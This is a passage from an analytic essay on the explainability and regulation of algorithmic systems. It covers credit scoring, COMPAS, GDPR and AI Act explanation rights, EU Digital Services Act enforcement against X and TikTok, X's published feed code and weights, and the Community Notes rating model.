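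Larger experiments have been less encouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors asked some 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model whose weights only some of them could see. Participants who saw a simple model with two features were better at predicting its estimates. But showing people the weights made them worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

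Sarah Jabbour and co-authors (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73.0% correctly without help. A good model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with explanations in the form of images highlighting the parts of the X-ray it had used. A model with a built-in bias lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. The images sometimes highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the illness, but the 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

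In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and adding explanations made no significant difference. The experiments covered various tasks and earlier models, so a trained risk officer might still benefit. Given these results, though, a firm that claims explanations will help its staff catch errors bears the burden of proof.

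### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explaining a black box is often the wrong approach. She says an explanation can't be completely faithful unless it is the same as the model, in which case nobody would need the original. If an explanation is wrong for one case in ten, an overseer can't tell which cases those are, and so can't trust it for any case. The alternative is an interpretable model, which people can follow directly.

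An explanation that predicts a model's output perfectly may still misdescribe how the model calculates it. Suppose a model rates defendants by age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second model that uses race could imitate these ratings quite well, but race would not be part of the first model's calculation. Rudin accuses ProPublica of making this mistake when it fitted its own model to the COMPAS scores and concluded that they depended on race. The criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's separate finding about false high-risk ratings, which came from comparing scores with outcomes.

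COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If people type each one in with a 1% chance of error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin compares it with a program called CORELS, which produced this complete model from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
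- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, another rule is added only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search took less than a minute, and the resulting rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone reading them can see that the first rule treats men and women differently, and can object to it.

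The comparison is damaging for COMPAS but is weaker evidence about learned models than it seems. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if it weren't a trade secret. Her experience with New York City's electricity grid is more relevant. Algorithms for predicting equipment failures differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions.

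Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally good interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her rule more strictly, as requiring the operator to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. It predicts that this would rule out black boxes for nearly all of these decisions, which is probably right because proving that no such model could ever be found is close to impossible.

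A model with a simple form can still be hard to understand, which is a problem for Rudin's argument. Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a weighted sum with thousands of inputs, or a very large decision tree, may be harder to follow than a small neural network. The apartment experiment is also a problem for her argument, because people who could read a simple model became worse at catching its mistakes. She can fairly reply that interpretability also helps the experts who build and check a model, whom that experiment didn't test.

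Complex models may also have an advantage over simple ones in trading. Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu (2020) used decades of US share data to compare ways of predicting returns. A trading strategy based on their best neural networks had more than twice the return per unit of risk of a leading regression-based strategy. They attributed the advantage largely to interactions between features, which simple sums miss. However, the trades were simulated on past data, and the regression used far fewer inputs. Still, even a small advantage can be worth a great deal to a trading firm, so Rudin's examples from courts and power grids don't settle whether simple models are good enough for trading.

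### The claim that interpretability costs 15 to 30%

Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* that making AI systems more interpretable typically reduces performance by 15 to 30%. They attribute this figure to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a much-cited overview of the field by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019).

The overview's discussion of the trade-off doesn't contain that figure. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that complex models are not necessarily more accurate, particularly when the data are well structured and the features are good. They argue that a trade-off appears when the pattern is complicated and there is enough varied data to learn it. Their chart shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises, but they call it "tentative" and say that earlier work inspired it, citing work from the explainable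 AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Rudin had already criticised a similar chart from that programme because its axes had no units and it wasn't generated from data.

The 15 to 30% range also means little without a definition of performance. A 15% drop could mean accuracy falling from 90% to 76.5%, or a trading strategy earning 8.5% a year instead of 10%. Rudin's examples show losses of zero to 1%, while the neural networks of Gu and co-authors more than doubled one measure of performance. The range is not a sound basis for deciding whether a firm needs a black box. A firm can estimate its own loss in performance by training a good interpretable model on its own data and comparing it with a black box.

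### Explaining trades and feeds in practice

SHAP and related feature-importance scores are the explanation methods UK financial firms use most, according to a 2024 survey that Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite in *Managing explanations*. About half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers. The survey covers banking and insurance as well as trading, and trading firms publish little about how they examine their strategies.

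Importance scores can help a trading firm spot a model that relies on something it shouldn't, such as a data column that accidentally includes tomorrow's prices. They are less suited to questions about conduct. Scoring each input to an order does not show whether the model places orders with the aim of cancelling them, because that is a pattern across many orders.

For a feed, an engineer first has to choose which number to explain. SHAP is linear, so a feature's credit in the final score is the weighted sum of its credits in the separate predictions. Suppose a post's score is P(like) + 15 × P(comment), and SHAP gives the reader's closeness to the poster a credit of 0.04 in P(like) and 0.01 in P(comment). Closeness then gets a credit of 0.04 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.19 in the final score. Of that, 0.15 comes from the comment term because of its weight of 15, which an explanation of the learned model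 alone would miss.

Counterfactual explanations have also been built for recommenders. PRINCE, a system by Azin Ghazimatin and co-authors (2020), finds the smallest set of a user's own past actions, such as ratings or purchases, without which a different item would have come first. The user can delete those actions, but she doesn't learn why the company wanted the system to weigh them that way. Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested that operators could use explanations to choose a recommender that relies less on signs of clickbait, even if it is slightly less accurate.

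### What regulators could do where explanations fall short

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, though the views are their own. They list the familiar defects of post-hoc methods. Explanations may be unfaithful, change sharply after a small change in the data, fail to apply to other cases or mislead, and there is no accepted measure of whether one is correct. The paper also describes LIME incorrectly, which illustrates how hard the subject is for regulators. According to a footnote, LIME gives higher weights to risk factors that leave the output similar, but it actually gives more weight to altered copies that resemble the original case.

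According to the paper, existing rules on financial models require the closest scrutiny of the riskiest models. A model is riskier partly because nobody can explain it, so the rules require the most explanation where it is hardest to provide. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates goes furthest, treating a supplier's model as unfit for use if the firm using it doesn't fully understand it.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would match the standard of explanation to the risk of each use. Firms would probably need several methods to explain a complex model, and might have to justify choosing that model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones under varied conditions. This is close to Rudin's weaker proposal, although Rudin does not accept the paper's view that better-performing models are often harder to explain.

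The more controversial suggestion is a waiver that would let a firm use a model that doesn't fully meet the standard if its performance were "unambiguously and significantly better" and the shortfall in explanation were limited. In return, the firm would repeatedly test whether the model gives stable results, monitor its outputs, and strengthen its data controls and human supervision. Circuit breakers would stop the model automatically in extreme conditions, and for important uses the firm would have to be ready to withdraw it quickly.

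Where banks use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, the paper suggests restricting the models to certain kinds of risk or setting a stricter output floor. Under the international Basel III rules, this floor prevents a bank's own models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets, which determine its required capital, below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give 100 and the bank's models give 60, the bank must use 72.5. A hypothetical floor of 85% would further limit how much an error in a model that nobody can explain could lower the bank's required capital.

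These safeguards resemble the limits and kill switches that regulators already require for trading algorithms, but the condition for getting a waiver would be hard to apply to trading. A strategy can look unambiguously better for years because the events that would ruin it haven't happened. For example, a portfolio insurer could have shown an excellent record in September 1987, the month before the stock market crash.

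## Legal rights to an explanation, 2018 onwards

Bank supervisors can demand an explanation from the firms they supervise, but an applicant rejected by a bank's model does not have that power. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives some rights directly to the people whose data an organisation uses. Four of its articles deal with automated decisions.

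Articles 13 and 14 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require an organisation to tell people if software alone makes decisions about them that have legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation must do this when it collects their data, or soon after it gets the data from someone else. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to such a decision unless they consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person still has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

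### A right in the preamble

None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision, but Recital 71, part of the law's preamble, refers to a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't create a right by itself.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it didn't. They argued that a notice under Article 13 goes out before there is any decision to explain, so it can only describe how the system works in general, and that Article 15 uses the same words. Others answered that people can't contest a decision they don't understand, so the right to contest implies a right to an explanation. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) takes this view and calls the right implicit,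 while *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) describes its extent as disputed.

Article 22 covers only certain kinds of decision, which is the more important limit for feeds and trading. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt the right would be effective, partly because many automated decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules. Putting one post above another rarely affects someone as much as refusing them a loan. A reader can ask for a copy of the personal data a feed uses, but will usually struggle to show that Article 22 applies to its ranking. A program that buys shares from an anonymous seller may use no personal data.

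### A refusal over ten euros a month

The court case that largely settled the dispute began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order and lost in October 2019, but Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, and the Viennese judges asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what information the company had to give her.

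An earlier judgment, in the SCHUFA case of 2023, had already addressed cases like this, where one company calculates the score and another refuses the contract. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court held a credit score to be an automated decision in itself if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. Without that ruling, the scoring company could have said that it had decided nothing, and the phone operator could have said that it didn't know how the score worked.

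The court ruled in CK's case, C-203/22, on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in enough detail for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. The court derived this requirement from the purpose of the access right, which is to let people state their case and contest the decision. The company must give this explanation even if its system is complicated.

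A formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. Suppose a company requires a score of 500 and a customer has 470. Another year at the same address would add 10 points, and deleting a late payment from her record would add 40. She now knows that she would have reached the required score without the late payment, and that she should dispute it if it was somebody else's. A formula with a hundred terms contains the same information, but she would have to find out what values the company had entered and do the calculation herself.

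The court's suggestion is very close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell in 2017, when they thought the law didn't require one. SHAP scores fit the suggestion less well, since they don't reliably show what a change in the data would do. The words "actually applied" may also be a problem for LIME, which describes a simplified copy of the model. The court did not say how closely an explanation has to match the model itself.

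Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim has to show the secret material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU added that a country can't pass a law that always refuses access to trade secrets, because the interests have to be weighed case by case. This is more than Eric Loomis got when he wanted to question his COMPAS score. But a customer still has no automatic right to see how a credit agency weights her data, and an authority that receives the material needs staff who can tell whether it describes the system in use.

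The judgment clarified CK's right to an explanation more than five years after she had won the order she was trying to enforce. It did not give her the explanation itself, because the CJEU only interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court. Few people will go to so much trouble over a €10 contract, so the ruling will matter mainly if companies change what they tell everyone.

### An explanation that nobody can use

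An accurate explanation may still be of little help to the person who receives it. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale raised this problem in 2017, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates it, saying that an explanation isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object to anything.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives examples from credit scoring. A rejected applicant might learn that her age of 55 contributed 40% to the decision, or that she would have got the loan at 50, but she can't change her age. Advice to cancel some credit cards would be more practical, but it wouldn't tell her whether the lender was entitled to count her age against her. Górski wants lenders to give a legal justification as well as a technical explanation. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit requires lenders to assess people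 on relevant information about their income, spending and finances, so a lender that used someone's social contacts would have to explain how those contacts count as such information.

His proposal would give the applicant a justification to dispute. But a lawyer can write a respectable justification for almost any refusal without knowing how the model reached it. The technical explanation therefore has to come first, so that someone can check whether the lender is justifying the decision it really made.

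### Where the AI Act's right stops

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people an express right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right covers cases in which a human makes the final decision.

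The list includes systems for selecting job applicants and assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but not trading algorithms or ordinary news feeds. A bank that uses a listed system to reject a job applicant may therefore owe her an explanation, but Article 86 gives no such right to someone who buys shares from the bank's trading system. Under MiFID II, regulators can ask trading firms to describe their algorithms, but investors hurt by a crash have no such power.

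Feeds come closest to being covered by the list where it includes systems intended for targeting job advertisements or influencing how people vote. A platform could reply that its general feed is intended for neither. Even for a targeted job advertisement, someone who never saw it would first have to discover that it existed, and then show that leaving her out was a decision that significantly affected her.

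Article 86 also doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover consumer credit scoring, because the credit directive has its own right to an explanation.

Whoever uses the system owes the explanation, even if another company built it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge is spread along the chain of suppliers. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the customers may not know those weaknesses. An employer that bought a hiring system may be able to describe its own procedure but explain little about why the software ranked one applicant below another.

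### The duties for feeds

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, regulates feeds directly. Most of the duties below apply only to "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

Article 27 requires platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, to state the main parameters of their recommendations in their terms and conditions, that is, which criteria matter most and why. They don't have to publish how much each criterion counts. For example, a platform that counts a comment 15 times as much as a like could say that it favours posts people are likely to discuss. A reader couldn't tell from that which of two posts would rank higher.

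Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use a profile of the reader. A chronological feed would qualify. This gives readers some control but no explanation, though comparing the two versions can show roughly what personalisation adds. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to stop switching Dutch users back to the profiled feed after they had chosen the other one. The campaign group that brought the case didn't need to know how the profiled feed worked in order to win.

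Articles 34 and 35 require the company to assess at least once a year whether its service contributes to certain risks, including illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, minors or mental health. It must consider how its recommender systems affect those risks and take reasonable measures to reduce them. It must also assess the risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The company writes the assessment itself, as Knight Capital did for its trading controls.

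Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit of whether the company has met its duties. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. The company chooses and pays the auditor, subject to rules on independence, and can remove confidential material from the published report. A positive opinion means that the company complied with the law, not that its feed is good for anyone.

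Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. They can ask a platform for data that is already publicly accessible, such as posts and view counts. Before they can get internal data, a national regulator has to vet them and their project. In both cases, the research must concern the kinds of risk that the companies have to assess.

Article 40 also lets the Commission demand an explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of a platform's algorithms. Under other articles, it can inspect premises, order access to algorithms and question staff about them. In January 2025, the Commission asked X, formerly Twitter, for internal documents on its recommender system and told the company to preserve records of future changes. These powers come closest to a right to have a feed explained, but the explanation goes to the Commission, and the public may never see it.

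### What the fine on X revealed

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, its first fine under the DSA. The 183-page decision concerned the blue check marks that X sells to subscribers, its archive of advertisements and its treatment of researchers. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) goes through the evidence.

X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for a check mark. X's advertising archive made a user's browser check for the report 100 times at two-second intervals, so even an empty report took 3 minutes and 20 seconds. One study found that the archive contained only 58% of the advertisements its French users had seen. X approved no researcher's application before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications.

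The decision covers ranking in much less detail. The Commission established that X makes subscribers' replies more visible, and that the boost increases with the price of the subscription. It also objected to X's ban on scraping (automatically collecting data from its pages), which researchers need in order to study its recommender system. The Commission didn't have to explain how the feed chooses posts, because it could prove these violations by testing the public tools and reading X's answers. It called the alleged infringements "self-explanatory". Fabbri suspects that proving a feed addictive will take investigative tools that this case didn't need.

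The Commission then declined to publish its decision. A US House of Representatives committee hostile to the European rules released it in January 2026. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, recounts that his organisation, EU DisinfoLab, asked why the Commission still hadn't published it. The Commission cited companies' commercial interests and said that publication "could jeopardize the willingness of undertakings to cooperate". That reason has some merit, since investigators depend on companies for documents, but withholding the decision conflicts with the law's aim of making platforms more transparent.

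### TikTok's feed under examination

The cases against TikTok deal with ranking more directly. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced preliminary findings against features it considered addictive. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. According to Mondaq's *Major Platform Hit With DSA Breach*, TikTok's risk assessment gave too little weight to signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how much minors used it at night. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that the Commission wanted TikTok to add effective screen breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission raised similar objections to Instagram and Facebook, including their personalised recommendations,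 according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

The European Commission issued a second set of preliminary findings on 6 November 2026, about TikTok's main "For You" feed. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which a user who interacts with videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. The Commission considers that TikTok did not properly assess this risk or do enough to reduce it. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that the Commission wants the feed redesigned, and that TikTok says the findings distort how its platform works. TikTok can reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

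TikTok's users already know that it shows people more of what they watch. The public summary doesn't show how quickly the feed narrows or how many users this affects, and it doesn't separate the feed's influence from the interests of people who were already unhappy. The Commission may have that evidence in its files, but the material it has published is mostly about whether TikTok looked for the problem.

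The risk assessment is still useful. It puts into law something close to what Kroll asked for by requiring the company to show why it considers its system acceptable. If TikTok never examined how much minors use the app at night, the Commission can object without first working out what the neural network does. The overseer then knows that the company lacked evidence that its feed was safe, but still doesn't know whether the feed is dangerous.

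### A registry in China and a leak in the United States

Since March 2022, China has required any company whose recommendation service can influence public opinion or mobilise people to register its algorithm with the internet regulator within ten working days of launching the service. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and the company's own assessment of it. The regulator published its first list, of 30 algorithms, in August 2022, with a short description of how each works.

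Users in China also have the right to switch off personalised recommendations, much as in the EU. But the same rules require companies to promote "mainstream" values, so the registry also helps the state influence what feeds show. The public entries describe in general terms the kinds of data and behaviour a system uses, and are about as informative as the main parameters European platforms disclose. The fuller assessments stay with the regulator, so outsiders can't judge what officials have learned from them.

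The United States has no comparable federal duty to register a feed, explain it or offer a version without profiling. Since the 1970s, federal law has required lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Members of Congress have proposed similar disclosure rules for feeds, but none have become law. Such a law would face a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that a platform's choice of which posts to display can be protected speech.

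Yet the most detailed public account of a large feed's priorities came from the United States, in documents Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook. The DSA doesn't require platforms to publish a feed's weights or their staff's doubts about them. The Commission can demand such material, but given its handling of the X decision, outsiders can't count on seeing what it finds.

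## What published feed code reveals, 2021 onwards

Facebook's weights became public through a leak, but Twitter published its own. It released much of its feed's code in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. The company, now called X, published the code of a rebuilt feed in January 2026 and added far more that August. It also publishes the code and data for Community Notes, a system in which volunteers correct misleading posts.

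### The weights of 2023

Twitter's 2023 feed ranked posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, much like Facebook's. ernests' *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* also lists 75 for a reply that the post's author engaged with, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. If a reader had a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.5% chance of replying, the predicted like added 0.025 to the post's score and the predicted reply added 0.0675.

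People who read the code disagreed about these numbers. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, as valuing a reply at 27 retweets. That is twice the value above if a retweet counts as 1. Twitter may have halved the weight, since the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes that the file changed once soon after the release. Allen may instead have confused retweets with likes. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, by mjtsai, repeats a list that reverses the order, with 30 for a like, 20 for a retweet and 1 for a reply. Those figures appear to belong to an earlier stage of the system, which searches for candidate posts, and weights are easy to misread without knowing where the system uses them.

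The NYU centre found that the release lacked key parameters, the full sets of input features, the trained model's weights and the data, so outsiders couldn't check the predictions that went into the score.

The code also contained labels for authors who were Democrats, Republicans or Elon Musk. Twitter's engineers said they used the labels only to collect statistics, and the company soon deleted them. Outsiders had reason to be suspicious, because six weeks before the release the newsletter Platformer had reported that engineers were boosting Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. Outsiders could not tell from the partial release whether such a boost was still running.

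### One model for everything

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new feed's code within seven days, including the code for advertisements, and to publish it again every four weeks with notes on what had changed. PPC Land (2026) reports that the first release came on 20 January.

The repository's introduction, X (2026), describes two sources of posts. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the reader follows. Another, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts. One neural network turns the reader's history into a list of numbers, and a second turns each post into a list of numbers. For each post, Phoenix multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. It keeps the posts with the highest totals.

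For example, suppose the lists have only two numbers and the reader's is (0.8, 0.1). A post with (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and one with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, so Phoenix ranks the first higher. The real lists are much longer, and training sets their values, so no engineer has decided what each position means.

Phoenix then ranks the posts from both sources with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, which X adapted from the Grok-1 model of its sister company xAI. The transformer uses the reader's recent likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability of each of 15 possible reactions to each post. It can't compare candidates with one another, so a post's score doesn't depend on the other candidates, and X can save the score and reuse it. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author used AI to trace the code, someone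 who refreshes the feed within three minutes may get posts from the same scored pool.

helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, describes the old system as having hundreds of hand-engineered features, meaning inputs that engineers had defined. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This makes the code shorter and easier to follow, but it moves most of the work of judging relevance into the trained model, which X did not publish. The January release also lacked the score's weights, the training data and any documentation of how X ranks advertisements. Çelebi (2026), in *Researchers label recent X algorithm release as a redacted version*, reports that researchers found little insight in it. German experts made a similar complaint in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, where they objected that the data behind the feed were unclear.

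Musk's timetable called for four updates by 12 May, but the introduction lists only one, dated 15 May. It added code for placing advertisements, along with a small trained model that outsiders could run. This model has two layers and isn't the one that ranks the live feed, so running it shows how the program works but not what a real reader would see. Musk had also promised in 2023 to keep the code up to date. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* says that X never did, which is slightly unfair because it did change the weights early on.

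### The weights come back

The next big release, on 13 August 2026, made the published code about 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The release included the score's weights, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists many of them.

| Predicted reaction | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
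| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, for negative feedback in general | −43.2 |
| Blocking the author | as above | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | as above | −58.8 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

With the new weights, a 0.5% chance of a reply adds 0.025, as much as a 5% chance of a like. In 2023, the same chance of a reply added almost three times as much.

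People soon divided 234, the size of the report weight, by 0.5, the like weight, and announced that one report cancelled 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. The formula, public since January, multiplies each weight by the chance that this particular reader will like or report the post, not by the number of people who already have. Antipov gives X's explanation that reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes. If the chances are 5% for a like and 0.005% for a report, the like adds 0.025 and the report subtracts about 0.012.

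*A Like Is Worth 0.5* also describes several adjustments that follow the sum. To stop one author from filling the feed, X keeps all of the score of the author's first post, 62.5% of the second's and 43.75% of the third's. These values fit the formula

share kept = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

where k is the number of the author's posts already ranked. Posts from accounts that the reader doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, and so do replies and reposts from accounts that the reader does follow. If two people follow each other, the weight of a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. With a 2% chance of a reply, this adds 0.30 to the score, as much as a 60% chance of a like.

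X says it removed hand-written features, but that claim covers only the model's inputs. Its engineers chose these numbers, which set the feed's priorities. Anyone can now see that the company wants friends to talk to each other and people to send links to others, and can object to either goal.

The code also shows how X filters posts. X removes some posts labelled as likely spam from the feeds of people who don't follow the author, but still shows them to followers. An author might therefore get the usual likes from followers and never learn why new readers had stopped coming. A pilot tool called "Under the Hood" now lets some users download a summary of the labels X has applied to their accounts and posts. These users can then look up what each label does in the code. The code for another filter, which X wrote for Brazil's 2026 elections, quotes the relevant law.

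### A preference without a line of code

*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, lists what X still withholds, including the trained weights of the live Phoenix model, the instructions for the AI that checks posts, the code that builds a reader's history, and the advertising auction.

Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, defended the release by pointing out that outsiders can see how the feed finds, ranks and filters posts, and can run some of the systems themselves. He also said X's engineers would consider changes that outsiders propose. X has a fair case, since no other large social network has published this much about its feed. The August release also ends the secrecy of the weights, which was one of the main complaints about January's release.

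In X's old code, favouritism towards an author could appear as a label or multiplier that a journalist could find. A trained model can learn to favour an author without any such line in the code. Suppose X had boosted an account for a year and then removed the boost. The training data would still include the likes and replies the account received because so many people saw it, and the model might learn to predict more of them. X might not have intended this, and its engineers might not know it had happened.

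Slashdot readers argued over whether X's feed had boosted Musk's posts. After he endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, views of his posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, according to figures one reader quoted. Some took the increase as evidence of a boost, but another replied that the endorsement was front-page news and would have drawn readers anyway. The 2026 code can't settle the argument because it doesn't record the 2024 settings.

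A researcher with access to the live model could test directly for favouritism by giving it the same post under different authors' names and comparing the scores. X has a good reason not to publish the model, because it includes learned information about individual users. But X could let vetted researchers submit test cases without giving them a copy.

Slashdot's readers also asked how anyone could know that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July Musk had promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outside reviewers check that it matches the running system. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that outside specialists reviewed the August code before its release. They could judge whether the code made sense, but they would have needed access to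 X's servers to check that X was running it.

### Notes that people on both sides find helpful

Community Notes avoids most of these problems. It began in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes the notes and ratings under pseudonyms, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the scoring program and compare the results with what X displays.

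Stefan Wojcik and seven colleagues, including Coleman, described the scoring model in 2022. It predicts each rating as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a constant, iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for the other terms. The factors fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The program infers these factors from which people tend to rate notes alike, without labels for who is on the left or the right. In the basic version, X displays a note if it has at least five ratings and iₙ is at least 0.40.

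Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater's own term is 0, and each rater has a viewpoint of either −1 or +1. Eight people rate note A, four from each side. On each side, two people give it 1 and two give it 0.5, for an average of 0.75. Viewpoint doesn't affect the ratings, so fₙ is 0. The note's own term is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, which is high enough for X to display the note.

Ten people rate note B. Eight have a viewpoint of −1 and give it 1, while two have a viewpoint of +1 and give it 0. The model fits these ratings exactly if

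0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 1 and 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 0

which gives iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = −0.5. X doesn't display note B, although its average rating of 0.8 is higher than note A's. Eighty more supporters from the same side wouldn't change the answer. The real program also penalises large values, and penalises the note's own term more than the viewpoint factors, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can. X has since added further models and checks.

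A volunteer who wants to know why X didn't display her note can rerun the program without certain ratings, or with a few more from the other side, and see exactly what it would have decided. She can't learn from this why people rated the note as they did, or whether two pseudonyms belong to the same person.

### Good notes that arrive late

Isaac Slaughter and co-authors (2025) studied about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. After X displayed a note, the post received 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than they estimated it would have without one. Over the post's whole life, the reduction in reposts was only about 12%, because most sharing had happened before the note appeared. Yuwei Chuai and co-authors (2024) found no evidence that introducing Community Notes had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and suspected that the notes came too slowly. The two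 results are compatible, because a note can reduce engagement with the post it accompanies and still do little about misinformation in general.

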